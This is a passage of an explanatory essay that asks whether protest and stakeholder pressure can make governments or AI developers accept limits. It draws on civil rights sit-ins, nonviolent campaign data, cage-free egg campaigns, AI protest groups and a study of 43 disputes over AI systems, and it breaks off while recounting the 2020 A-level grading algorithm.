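# Whether public or stakeholder pressure can make governments or AI developers accept limits short of their aims

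## What it means to accept a limit, and how pressure can bring it about

Governments and companies regularly face opposition from people who have no part in their decisions. Voters remove a party from office, workers strike, customers go elsewhere, and residents fight a building permit. Sometimes the decision-makers concede something, and political scientists and sociologists have debated when and why since the 1970s. The debate now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general models. Some governments want them to succeed, while part of the public wants the work slowed, capped or put under outside control. To judge whether opponents can achieve this, we must first define what would count as success.

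### Aims, limits and settlements

An **aim** is what the government or developer set out to achieve, as it stated or showed before the pressure began. The timing matters because a company under attack can say it never wanted what its opponents object to. A **limit** is a restriction that leaves the aim partly unmet, such as a pause, a ban on one use, a cap, or an outside check. A **settlement** is an outcome in which the government or developer accepts a limit even though it could have kept pursuing its full aim. An army that stops because it has lost its war, or a company that stops because it has run out of money, has not settled, because it could not have continued.

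**Pressure** means losses or threats imposed by people who cannot make the decision themselves. A **stakeholder** is an employee, customer, investor, regulator or host community with an interest in a developer and some leverage over it. **Leverage** is control of something the decision-maker needs, such as votes, labour, permits, money or legal approval. A county that declares a moratorium (a temporary halt) on permits for large data centers has leverage, while someone who signs a petition against them has very little, at least until the next election.

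The gap between aim and outcome can sometimes be measured. In *Protest and Opportunities*, Felix Kolb studied opposition to nuclear power in eighteen industrial democracies. For the years before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, he calculated the percentage by which the nuclear capacity each country built fell short of what it had intended to build. The figure doesn't show how much of the shortfall the opponents caused, which is harder to establish.

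Pressure can have four outcomes. The decision-maker may change nothing. It may make a symbolic change, which alters words, committees or timetables but not the aim. It may accept a partial limit, which takes away some of what it wanted, or it may abandon the aim altogether. One package can include several of these outcomes, so it is safer to classify the response to each demand separately.

In 1968, Northern Ireland's devolved government at Stormont, run by unionists who wanted to keep the province in the United Kingdom, faced a civil rights movement on behalf of the Catholic minority. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, follow two of the movement's demands, fair access to public housing and universal suffrage in local elections. The local vote still depended on paying local property tax, and companies had votes of their own. On 22 November, Prime Minister Terence O'Neill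 published a Five-Point Plan that promised fairer housing allocation, an ombudsman for complaints and a review of emergency police powers. The plan withheld universal suffrage but abolished the company vote, which let the government claim that it supported equality at the ballot box. The housing promise looks like a partial limit, provided that the government carried it out, while the voting concession is much closer to a symbolic one.

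Decision-makers have more reason to blur the line between symbolic change and a real limit than any other. **Absorption** means answering pressure with delay, symbols or small changes while keeping the aim in place, and it takes many forms. *Managing Protest*, a chapter on how corporations handle protesters, lists six strategic orientations: avoidance, acquiescence, compromise, sidestepping, confrontation and prevention. Going by the labels, only acquiescence and compromise require the company to give anything up. Consultation may also fall short of a real limit. *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* (Doowon Suh, 2012) takes two terms from the sociologist William Gamson. In "preemption", those in power grant the demand but keep the movement out of the decision, while in "cooptation" they let the movement in but grant nothing. Opponents who win seats on an advisory board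 have been coopted until the board changes what the organisation does. Preemption can be a real limit even though the protesters get no credit for it.

### Four routes from pressure to a decision

Pressure works most simply by making it more expensive or slower to go on, through strikes, boycotts, lawsuits or blocked sites. The people in charge don't have to change their minds. In Birmingham, Alabama, the real estate magnate Sidney Smyer led the business side towards integration in 1963 after weeks of boycotts, sit-ins and marches. The historian Kevin Young quotes him as saying that May, "I'm still a segregationist", but "I'm not a damn fool."

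A second route is the threat of removal from office. It works on elected leaders, depending on how soon the next election is, how many voters care enough to switch, and whether a rival party offers them anything different. It works poorly on a company, because only directors and large shareholders can dismiss the chief executive, not customers or neighbours. King (2011) expects disruption to matter more in companies than in states because a few senior managers make a company's decisions, which leaves outsiders few regular ways to influence them.

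Pressure can also change what leaders believe. They may come to think the project is dangerous or wrong or, perhaps more often, learn how strong the opposition is. *Trouble in Store*, the study by Ingram, Yue and Rao (2010) of Wal-Mart's new stores, reports that 35% of the company's proposals for stores between 1998 and 2005 met a protest. In some formal models, where activists and company know everything about each other, protest hardly ever happens because each side can foresee the result and avoid the fight. An obvious reading of the Wal-Mart figure is that the two sides don't know each other's strength beforehand and learn it by fighting. Onlookers also learn from these fights. Wal-Mart was less likely to open a proposed store where protesters had already blocked one in a nearby city.

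Finally, pressure can change the governing coalition, the groups and people whose support a leader needs to rule. Newly enfranchised voters can enter it, a party can leave it, or a prime minister can dismiss the minister who blocks a compromise. Such changes are slow but tend to last, since the people now in the coalition no longer need to protest.

Kolb lists five mechanisms. Three of them, disruption, public preference and political access, match the routes through cost, removal and coalition fairly well. The other two, the courts and international politics, bring in a judge or a foreign government with leverage that the protesters lack. The routes can also work against each other. McAdam and Su, cited in the Biggs and Andrews study described below, found that large and disruptive demonstrations during the Vietnam War drew more attention from Congress but had a negative effect on votes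 for peace.

### Disruption cost and concession cost

Joseph Luders of Yeshiva University built the most useful model of the first route. He applied it in 2006 to businesses facing the US civil rights movement, and in a 2010 book, *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change*, to political authorities too. Luders (2010), in *Conclusion*, the book's last chapter, complains that scholars had paid too little attention to the targets of protest and to what protest costs them. A target, in his account, weighs two losses. **Disruption cost** is what it expects to lose if it refuses and the opposition continues. **Concession cost** is what it expects to lose by granting the demand. Turner and De Fazio give his four predicted responses in a grid:

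| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out firmly |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

The lunch counter sit-ins in the American South show how the costs arise. In 1960 Black students began to occupy seats at counters that refused to serve them. *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) explains that the stores were exposed to a high disruption cost because they invited Black customers in to shop, lived partly off that trade, and stood in downtown districts where a conflict also kept white shoppers away. Concession cost depended on third parties, above all on whether white customers would boycott a store that gave in. In Austin the managers of two national chains, Woolworths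 and Kress, would not desegregate unless locally owned stores did the same. Six stores in Nashville dealt with this problem by desegregating on the same day, on a trial basis and without telling the press beforehand. A concession that would ruin a firm acting alone may cost it very little if its competitors make the same concession.

Outsiders can also easily misjudge how much a decision-maker would lose by conceding. In *The Calculus of Compromise*, Luders (2010) grants that the vast majority of southern whites preferred segregation, but argues that few of them gained much from segregated lunch counters or schools and that, in most places, few were ready to organise for long in their defence. An opinion poll would have made the system look far stronger than it was. The same caution applies when any decision-maker calls an aim vital, and the test is how much it would lose by giving that aim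 up.

Turner and De Fazio object that Luders leaves out conviction. Their example is William Craig, Stormont's home affairs minister. Loyalist groups wrote to him threatening retaliation if civil rights marches went ahead, and the marches were becoming costlier to the government. Since conceding and resisting both carried high costs, Luders's account implies that Craig should have vacillated. Instead he resisted throughout, lost his cabinet post for it, and kept resisting for years. Turner and De Fazio propose counting emotional and ideological costs too.

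It is sensible to count conviction as part of the concession cost, but every refusal then fits the model unless there is evidence of the conviction from before the refusal. The cabinet as a whole fits the model better than Craig does. On 13 November 1968 it banned new marches in Derry for a month, and nine days later it offered reforms. This is very much how a vacillator behaves, although Craig was largely responsible for the ban. People within a government or company have different things to lose, so one stubborn minister does not determine what the rest will do.

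### A worked example with invented numbers

In an invented example, a company plans to sell a product for several uses, and opponents demand that it stop. If it refuses, it expects six months of boycotts and lawsuits costing $2 million a month, or $12 million in total. It also sees a 20% chance that legislators will impose a ban costing it $40 million, which adds an expected $8 million. Refusal therefore has an expected cost of $20 million.

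A full stop would cost the company 60, more than refusing would, so it refuses. It would refuse even if the ban were certain, because refusing would then cost 52. A partial limit, giving up one of the uses, would cost 15. If accepting that limit ends the pressure, the company accepts, because refusing would cost 5 more.

Now suppose that half of the expected cost of opposition remains after the concession, because some of the opponents wanted a full stop and carry on. The company pays 15 for the limit and still faces 10 from the opposition. The total is 25, more than the cost of refusing, and it turns the limit down. Write *D* for the disruption cost, *C* for the concession cost and *r* for the share of *D* that survives the concession. The company accepts only if

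*C* + *rD* < *D*, which is the same as *C* < (1 − *r*)*D*.

With *C* at 15 and *D* at 20, *r* has to stay below a quarter. Opponents must therefore be able to stop their pressure as well as start it, because a movement that can bring people out to protest but cannot send them home has nothing to offer in return for a concession.

How long the company expects the trouble to last matters just as much. If it believes the boycott will collapse after three months, refusing costs 14, which is less than the 15 that the partial limit would cost. Southern business and political leaders seem to have reasoned this way. Biggs and Andrews report that many of them at first expected the sit-ins to die out, and that by May 1960 a store manager was complaining that he could see no end to them.

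Some evidence suggests that the ability to stop matters in practice. In the sit-in campaigns, the students who started the disruption mostly stayed out of the negotiations, which older and better connected leaders conducted. Biggs and Andrews found that sit-ins were more likely in cities with a chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality, a small activist organisation. The size of the local branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a long-established membership body, made no difference to whether sit-ins happened, but it was associated with their success. The odds of desegregation by the end of 1960 were almost four times as high in a city with a branch of 354 members as in one with a branch of 22. This result is not secure, since the association weakens when they use a second list of desegregated cities.

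In Northern Ireland, by contrast, O'Neill's concession hurt him politically without ending the marches. After his Five-Point Plan, the moderate Northern Ireland Civil Rights Association called a truce, but People's Democracy, a student group formed that October, planned another march, which Turner and De Fazio describe as a step towards radicalising the conflict.

The invented company can also settle in bad faith, accepting the limit and then resuming once the protesters leave. Opponents who foresee this will keep protesting, and the bargain will fail. An outside check, or a permit that somebody else has to renew, gives opponents a reason to trust the bargain.

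### The problem of cause

If a government accepts a limit after a year of protest, the protest is one possible reason. The government may also have been losing on the battlefield, or an accident may have frightened people who never protested. The project may have become too expensive, or a rival may have acted first or dropped out. The leader may have already wanted the limit and welcomed the protest as political cover.

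Nuclear power shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. Kolb notes that some scholars doubt whether protest caused the cuts in national nuclear programmes, and he analyses the months and years after Chernobyl separately because the accident is an obvious rival explanation. In other cases the rival cause is hidden. Suh recounts how Soule and colleagues used US data from 1956 to 1979 to test the common claim that the women's movement had increased legislative support for women's issues. The apparent effect was spurious. The movement and legislative support were correlated because the growing number of women in paid work had both helped the movement and improved women's position.

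Sceptics such as Burstein and Sausner go further, arguing that protest is too rare to affect policy and that parties and public opinion shape it instead. Marco Giugni reaches the same conclusion, arguing that movements are minorities with little power. Most studies that total protests across a country or state and look for an effect on laws a year later find no direct effect. Biggs and Andrews reply that such totals obscure local effects, since a march in one legislator's district may influence only that legislator.

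The choice of cases introduces another bias, this time towards overstating the effect of protest, because scholars prefer to write about strong movements and famous victories. According to Kolb, comparative work on nuclear power repeatedly studied France, Germany, Sweden and the United States. It mostly passed over Belgium and Japan, where mobilisation was weak, and Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg, where opponents prevented the first plants from being built. Leaving out those last three countries, however, understates the effect of protest.

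Four kinds of evidence help to separate pressure from its rivals.

**Timing** is the easiest evidence to check. If pressure caused a concession, the pressure must have come first, and the concession should follow a rise in pressure more closely than it follows a lost battle or a budget crisis. Biggs and Andrews counted only the sit-ins between 1 February and 14 April 1960. Nashville, the first southern city in their data to open its lunch counters, did so on 11 May, so every sit-in they counted came before any city conceded. Timing can mislead when a leader gives way early to prevent a protest that everybody expects.

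**Private records** can show what participants were worried about. Turner and De Fazio use the minutes of a meeting at 10 Downing Street on 4 November 1968, eighteen days before the Five-Point Plan. A British minister, Alice Bacon, told the Stormont delegation that television pictures of the Londonderry riot had created strong feeling in Britain for "one man, one vote". Pressure from a street in Derry had thus reached Stormont through British viewers and ministers. Minutes don't reveal what ministers privately thought, however, because ministers argue for effect in front of each other. State papers also usually open only decades later, and company papers may never open unless someone leaks them or a court demands them.

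**Comparison cases** show what happened where the pressure was absent or weaker and other conditions were much the same. They are the main strength of the lunch counter study. Of 334 southern cities, 66 had sit-ins in those ten weeks. Biggs and Andrews allowed for the strength of local organisations, the segregationist vote, Black incomes and many other factors, and found that a sit-in multiplied the odds of desegregation by the end of 1960 by about five. That would raise a one-in-five chance to a little better than even. The estimate falls only to 4.3 when they compare cities within the same state, but to 2.8, just short of conventional statistical significance, when they drop one variable on Black employment. The study is strong evidence that protest can force a concession, but conditions favoured the protesters, who had exposed shops as targets and were part of a wave of protest across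 the region. Even so, only 90 of the 334 cities had desegregated a lunch counter by the end of 1961.

Comparisons between cities can miss pressure that spreads from one to another. Some cities, including Orlando, desegregated their lunch counters after very little local protest, perhaps because the owners had seen what happened in neighbouring cities. A researcher who treats such a city as free of pressure will underestimate what protest achieved.

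**Natural experiments** deal with differences that nobody thought to measure. They use chance events that put more pressure on some places than on others, such as rain that keeps protesters at home in one town but not in the next. Since the weather has nothing to do with a town's politics, a later difference between the wet towns and the dry ones probably comes from the protest. The method needs many similar places and pressure that varies by chance, so it suits local elections and legislative votes far better than a single decision by a president or chief executive.

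## The case that sustained opposition can force a settlement

Those who expect pressure to work argue that leaders depend heavily on other people's cooperation. A president cannot collect taxes or clear a public square alone, and a chief executive cannot train a model without engineers, electricity and investors. If enough of the people a leader relies on stop cooperating at the same time, the leader may lose more by carrying on than by compromising.

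The best-known version of the argument concerns governments. The political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth argued in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) that the costs of continued repression "may force a regime to accommodate nonviolent campaigns more often than violent ones". They use "nonviolent campaigns" to mean strikes, boycotts and mass disobedience as well as marches. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) add, in a book of the same title, that support from citizens "helps separate regimes from their main sources of power".

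The separation is supposed to happen in steps. The public is more likely to side with unarmed people beaten by police than with an armed group fighting them, so repression tends to bring out more protesters. Foreign governments may impose sanctions. Soldiers and officials begin to doubt their orders, and they can change sides more safely because the movement is not trying to kill them. Officials also find it easier to bargain with people who haven't been killing their colleagues. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) describes how Serbian security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators in 2000, and how many white business owners in South Africa came out in support of the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and global sanctions had hurt them.

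### The record of mass campaigns

To test the argument, Stephan and Chenoweth assembled data on 323 major campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which tried to overthrow a regime, end a foreign occupation or win secession. They counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on that result. Campaigns that missed their goal but won significant concessions, such as local autonomy, were "limited successes", and the rest were failures. By this measure, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, the nonviolent ones were over six times more likely to succeed fully.

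The data support the main result better than the proposed mechanism. Defections in the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chance of success, as the theory predicts. But nonviolent methods had no statistically significant effect on whether those forces defected. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that their measure missed other shifts of loyalty, such as those among civilians and bureaucrats in many of the 1989 revolutions. They may be right, but then the evidence that nonviolent methods shift loyalties, the central step in the argument, comes from case histories.

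The list of campaigns may also make nonviolence look more successful than it was. Protest movements that the police crush in their first week are rarely named or recorded in the literature, and Stephan and Chenoweth call this the study's major limitation. They asked experts to identify failed campaigns missing from the list. According to the encyclopedia article *3.5% rule*, Alexei Anisin says that the data still omit failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions. He also objects that the data leave out unarmed violence, such as stone-throwing and burning cars, which helped some revolutions to succeed.

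Later data show a similar pattern up to about 2010. Chenoweth reports that, of the 565 campaigns that began and ended between 1900 and 2019, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded. Success rates since 2010 are much lower, at under 34% for nonviolent campaigns and 8% for violent ones. Chenoweth gives more weight to changes in the movements themselves, though governments may also have learned how to divide movements and provoke them into violence. Average turnout at a campaign's peak fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010, and organisers came to rely more on demonstrations and less on general strikes and mass disobedience, which are more disruptive.

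Even the successes are mostly not settlements. A dictator who flees the country has lost power rather than accepted a limit on it. Limited success is the category closest to a settlement, and in the longer record nonviolent campaigns achieved it only slightly more often than violent ones (16% against 12%). The 2008 article estimated a far larger advantage, with repressive regimes about twelve times more likely to grant limited concessions to nonviolent campaigns than to violent ones. That estimate covers only campaigns that met repression and adjusts for other conditions, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but it would be unwise to rely on the larger one.

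The most famous claim from this research is the "3.5% rule", which says that no government has withstood a challenge by 3.5% of its population during a peak event. In Britain that would mean about 2.4 million people. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, treats it as a description of past movements and "a tendency, rather than a law". In Bahrain, a movement that drew over 6% of the population at its peak failed decisively between 2011 and 2014. Most successful mass nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%.

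The turnout may also be a sign of wider support that matters more than the turnout itself. Chenoweth, in a passage reproduced by the Commons Library, a collection of material for activists, describes large-scale participation as "usually the tip of the iceberg", with much wider support beneath it. If that wider support is what frightens a government, a large protest without it would put less pressure on the government. An article published by PBS (2023) points out that social media has made it much easier to bring out 3.5% of a population than it was 50 or 100 years ago. A crowd of a given size may therefore be weaker evidence of support than it used to be.

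The most important objection here, made by Matthews (2020) in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, is that the data behind the 3.5% rule come from campaigns against autocratic regimes and military occupations. Extinction Rebellion, a British climate movement, was trying to change policy in liberal democracies, yet it took the rule as a guarantee that it would succeed once it had mobilised 3.5% of the population. Stephan and Chenoweth had also left out major social and economic campaigns, including the US civil rights movement.

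The objection is correct that nobody can take a success rate from revolutions and apply it to a campaign for a cap on the size of AI training runs. It does less damage to the underlying argument, and in one respect it helps, because a government loses far less by giving up part of a policy than by giving up power. Opponents should therefore need less disruption to win a concession. Stephan and Chenoweth also found that campaigns against more democratic governments were more likely to succeed. But soldiers are not going to desert over AI policy, and most citizens of a democracy who dislike a policy keep paying their taxes and wait for the next election. The argument therefore needs evidence that protest can change elections.

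### Rain on Tax Day

Such evidence exists for the Tea Party, a conservative and libertarian movement against the Democratic-controlled US federal government. Its first large national protest was on 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due, when between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended more than 500 rallies. Simply comparing places with large and small rallies would reveal little about the rallies' effect on votes, because conservative districts would probably have had bigger rallies and more Republican votes anyway.

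Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, avoided this problem by using rain as a natural experiment. They compared places that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain on the day of the rallies with places that stayed dry but had a similar chance of rain in April.

Madestam and colleagues found that an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the share of the population protesting raised the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 congressional elections by 1.9 percentage points. In a hypothetical district with 700,000 residents and 200,000 voters, that is 700 more protesters and a gain equivalent to about 3,800 votes. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts, and Democratic incumbents were more likely to retire if the rally in their district was dry. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with rainfall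 on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none produced a cumulative effect as large as that of the day of the rallies.

The estimated effect per protester depends on the assumption that rain changed politics only by changing how many people came. Rain may also make a rally shorter, duller and less likely to make the local news. In that case, the study still shows that the rallies mattered, but some of the effect it attributes to each extra protester came from the quality of the event.

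The study is more useful to supporters of pressure for what it suggests about why the rallies worked. Madestam and colleagues think that people met at the rallies, formed local groups, and went on to recruit, raise money and persuade their neighbours. On their account, these groups are why one sunny afternoon still had effects a year and a half later. The findings fit less well with the theory that politicians learn from protests what voters already want, because a dry day reveals nothing about voters' opinions and the effect on incumbents' voting did not fade as better information arrived.

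Still, the Tea Party had an advantage over many movements, because one of the two main parties already leaned its way and welcomed its votes. The study measures votes in elections and in Congress, and doesn't show the Obama administration giving up any particular part of its programme. It does show that protest can raise the threat of removal from office, which opponents of AI are counting on when they try to move politicians.

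### Mass protest against AI

PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, wants to halt development of more capable frontier models. Pull the Plug was founded in Britain at the end of 2025 by Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped start Extinction Rebellion. It wants citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would study how AI should be developed and make legally binding decisions about it. An assembly could impose limits or decide against them. Climate and economic campaigners have asked for assemblies before and have rarely got far, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, a report from the two groups' joint march in London in February 2026.

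Both groups are trying to build a coalition between people who fear that AI could kill everyone and people who object to what it already does to jobs, art or privacy. The two camps have often been at odds, but Lurken argues that their concerns need not compete. At the march, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, listed the differences among the marchers and told them, "We've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." Attendance peaked at about 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer.

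Research on what moves people to act gives the groups a reason to broaden their appeal. In a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, the research organisation Social Change Lab asked how willing people were to act after reading about one of several harms from AI. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. At least in Britain, local anger about data centers is therefore a better way to recruit people than PauseAI's central worry, human extinction.

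A broad coalition makes refusing its demands more damaging, but it is also harder to satisfy. The marchers in London included picture-book illustrators who say that AI companies have stolen their work, people worried about water use, and a musician who wanted the authorities to license legitimate uses of AI and forbid the rest. A pause on training larger models would do nothing for the illustrators, because existing models would still produce pictures. A government that granted one group's demand would still face the others, and the broader the coalition, the larger the share of it that would remain opposed.

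Supporters reply that politicians respond to votes, and that voters don't have to agree on everything to punish the same candidate. They argue that industry money has the most influence while an issue is technical and obscure, and less once the issue can decide who wins a seat. In early 2026 Tyler Johnston, who runs the technology watchdog The Midas Project, told Computer Weekly that lawmakers who had sided with the industry against regulation "may start to face electoral consequences". Computer Weekly itself judged the effect of grassroots opposition on AI's development to be unclear.

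### Pressing one company at a time

Others who want to restrain AI would rather not wait for an election or a mass movement. Their model is the campaign against cages for laying hens, in which a small professional staff presses a named company to adopt a specific policy.

Campaigners usually begin by meeting a company and asking it to buy only cage-free eggs. If it refuses, they target it with petitions, then protests and bad publicity, which take up management time and may reduce sales. Different organisations often take different roles. Compassion in World Farming works closely with the industry, while The Humane League is willing to attack a company in public. A manager alarmed by The Humane League has a reason to make a deal with Compassion in World Farming. Once the company signs, the campaigners move on to the next one. Because they are permanent staff with a single demand, they can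 stop the pressure when they get what they asked for, which the organisers of a mass march can't easily do.

Between 2015 and 2018, nearly all the biggest food retailers, caterers and fast food chains in the United States and Europe promised to go cage-free. Advocates then took the method to countries such as Brazil and Thailand. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of this work, counted about 3,000 new corporate animal welfare policies in ten years. Writing around 2023, he reported that 88% of the companies that had promised to go cage-free by the end of the previous year had done so, almost 1,000 of them. Bollard had an interest in the result, and his figure leaves out companies with later deadlines, which may include the slower ones. Even so, it suggests that many companies keep the promises they make under pressure from protesters.

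It is less clear how much of this resulted from pressure. One supporter of the model recalls that the British branch of The Humane League won about fifty commitments in its first year with a single employee, mostly by asking for things nobody had asked for before. Those companies may have known what happened to firms that refused. They may also have agreed because complying cost them little.

Campaigners with other aims have used similar methods. Opponents of the death penalty disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections. Boycotts by American opponents of abortion seem to have worked better when they targeted all of one company's products than when they targeted one type of product from every company. This suggests that an AI boycott would work better against a company such as Microsoft, which sells many things to many people, than against a specialised developer such as OpenAI.

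By 2023 some animal campaigners were turning to AI and asking what AI groups could learn from them. One who had recently left The Humane League observed that PauseAI and similar groups made radical demands, since they wanted to stop all large training runs, but used milder tactics than many of The Humane League's campaigns. Others thought harsher tactics unwise while developers and governments said they favoured regulation. Supporters of confrontation answered that companies often fail to do what they say they will, and that someone has to hold them to it.

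AI campaigners had no equivalent of the cage-free egg, a certified standard that a food company can promise to meet and an inspector can check by counting cages. A promise to develop AI safely is more like a promise that farm animals will lead happy lives, which companies will gladly make because nobody can show that they have broken it. Animal campaigners once faced a similar problem with chickens bred to grow too fast, because they didn't yet know which slower-growing breeds were best. They asked companies to promise to use whatever breeds a named certifier approved once the research was finished. AI campaigners could similarly ask developers to commit to tests that an independent body will approve later, but that body would have to exist and both sides would have to trust it. The delay would also be a disadvantage, because safeguards become harder to introduce as a technology becomes established.

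The more serious doubt is that a concession could cost an AI developer much more than it costs a food company. From experience, the former Humane League campaigner came to much the same view as Luders, that most companies simply weigh the cost of the campaign against the cost of the concession. Cage-free eggs cost a low double-digit percentage more than ordinary ones, they are one ingredient among many, and a company can start buying them within months, so the most it can lose is small and easy to estimate. A developer that accepts a limit on its models may fall behind its rivals, and if the technology is worth what developers believe, there is no obvious ceiling on that loss. When Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, Google treated it as an emergency despite holding over 90% of the search market.

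Defenders of the method answered that the race also makes developers more vulnerable to disruption. If a few months' lead is worth billions, a strike or lawsuit that delays a developer by a few months is a very large threat, and the former Humane League campaigner came to accept this. But the race also makes any delay from conceding more harmful to the developer, so whether it has reason to concede depends on the size of the demand. A developer that fears losing two months to a lawsuit has good reason to accept an outside test that takes two weeks, but not a six-month pause, unless its rivals will pause too.

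## The case that governments and developers absorb pressure and keep their aims

People who doubt the power of protest also think the outcome depends on the size of the demand. They say governments and companies give up what matters little to them, refuse the rest, and wait. Protesters have jobs and families and cannot stay angry for years, while a ministry or a company employs people to pursue its aim full time. Once the reporters have gone, those people can carry out a promise slowly, narrow it, or bring back the old plan under another name.

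Protesters may also tire over the years, but a government or developer would lose as much by giving up a central aim in the fifth year as in the first. The doubters can accept that protesters win concessions, but they claim that the concessions rarely affect the aim, or don't last.

### Forty-three disputes over AI

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on AI. The researchers found 87 candidate cases by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and by adding cases from news coverage and earlier academic studies. They kept a case only if identifiable people had taken concrete action and made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, which ruled out manifestos and online arguments. They stopped at 43 cases, when further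 ones no longer revealed new patterns.

One researcher coded every case for who complained, what they complained about, how the organisation responded and how the dispute ended. Two others each checked half. They disagreed with the first coder on 12 cases, mostly because of missing evidence, and resolved the disagreements by finding more sources.

Pi and colleagues sort the organisations' responses into six types.

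| Response | Example | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misled a customer about a fare, was a separate legal entity | A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him |
| Denying or downplaying harm | An executive of the US National Eating Disorders Association accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot | The association withdrew the chatbot |
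| Restricting who can complain, and where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not cover a firm based in New York | A court rejected the argument |
| Justifying the algorithm | Arkansas officials called a tool that cut many people's home care "much more objective" than human assessors | The state replaced the tool after losing in court |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Houston's school district kept teachers from examining the proprietary formula that rated them | The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not challenge |
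| Conceding a little and delaying | Amazon contested a French fine of €32 million for intrusive monitoring of warehouse workers | Amazon continued the monitoring during its appeal |

Most of these tactics eventually failed, which counts against the view that organisations can absorb any pressure. But they delayed change, and other people were harmed in the meantime. Nearly half of those who relied on the Arkansas programme had their care cut sharply in 2016, and the state didn't replace the tool until 2019. Pi and colleagues point out that denial forces people to spend time and money proving that they were harmed, which is hardest for the poorest.

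The outcomes of the disputes fall into four levels. At the individual level, people received money or had a decision reversed. At the system level, the organisation repaired or abandoned the AI system. At the structural level, a law, a policy or the way an organisation ran a service changed. The fourth level covers symbolic gestures and unresolved disputes. One case can reach several levels, in any order. Character.AI, whose chatbots were popular with teenagers, announced an end to open-ended chats for under-18s before any of the families suing it had won or settled, for example.

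According to the coding in Pi and colleagues' case table, organisations abandoned the contested system or feature in 16 of the 43 cases. Another 13 had produced only symbolic responses or were still in dispute. These counts are not reliable success rates, because the search could find only disputes that had reached the press, a court or a regulator. It missed complaints that organisations quietly ignored or quietly fixed. Pi and colleagues also drew on earlier research into decisions to discontinue algorithms, which probably raises the number of abandonments. They stopped when no new patterns appeared, which is a sensible way to list tactics but a poor way to measure how often each one works.

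An organisation can also abandon a system but keep its aim. Stanford's hospitals dropped the algorithm that had left frontline doctors out of the first COVID-19 vaccinations, but continued vaccinating staff by another method. Clearview withdrew from Canada but kept operating elsewhere.

### Why some demands stall

Pi and colleagues identify five factors that affected how far a challenge got. One is whether the harm is tangible and traceable to a culprit. Job applicants who accuse the software firm Workday of discrimination have struggled to show this, since thousands of them applied to many different employers that used its screening tools. Coalitions helped by making a dispute visible. Organisations weighed costs much as Luders would expect, so a cheap alternative to the disputed system also helped. Framing mattered too, and the families suing Character.AI drew attention to a pattern that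 a single lawsuit would not have shown.

The fifth factor is whether a limit can be enforced. Anthropic, a frontier developer, agreed in 2025 to pay authors at least $1.5 billion and destroy its datasets of pirated books because it was facing trial in a US court. European regulators have fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million, but the company has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction. Even Anthropic kept most of what it wanted, because the judge had already ruled that it could train on books it had bought.

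According to Pi and colleagues, strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another, so a large coalition cannot replace a court with power over the company. The factors also matter at different times. Challengers first have to show who caused the harm, and after they win they need someone to enforce the result.

Pi and colleagues' most important finding for AI concerns three challenges that failed despite being organised and visible. One opposed facial recognition in São Paulo's metro, another opposed Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, and the third was a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI models. They see two obstacles. The harm was mostly still anticipated, so people disputed who was responsible and felt little urgency, and the demand threatened a core interest of the organisation. They advise people in this position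 to gather evidence and win procedural safeguards before demanding that a system be withdrawn.

Both obstacles were present in all three cases, so these cases alone can't show which matters more, but two others in the sample help. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to scan photos on users' devices for images of child sexual abuse. Privacy groups objected, and Apple paused the plan the next month and later cancelled it. In New Zealand, critics raised ethical concerns about a plan to predict which children were at risk of abuse, and a minister halted it. Opponents won both times before the anticipated harm had occurred, but neither Apple nor the New Zealand government depended on the project.

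Cruise, a self-driving taxi company, had a core interest in keeping its cars on the road. But after one of them dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023, California suspended its permit and Cruise recalled its fleet. By then the harm had happened, and the regulator controlled a permit that Cruise needed. A threatened core interest therefore seems to be the harder obstacle, though it can be overcome. Opponents of frontier AI face it in full, because frontier developers exist to train more capable models.

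### The exam algorithm and the pause letter

In 2020 the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide which university most English 18-year-olds attend. Teachers submitted grades and rankings instead, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, adjusted them with an algorithm, aiming to keep results broadly in line with previous years. When students received their results on 13 August, the algorithm had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. Students protested and threatened legal action. Prime Minister Boris Johnson had called the system "robust", but dozens of his party's MPs complained, The London Economic (2020) reported.

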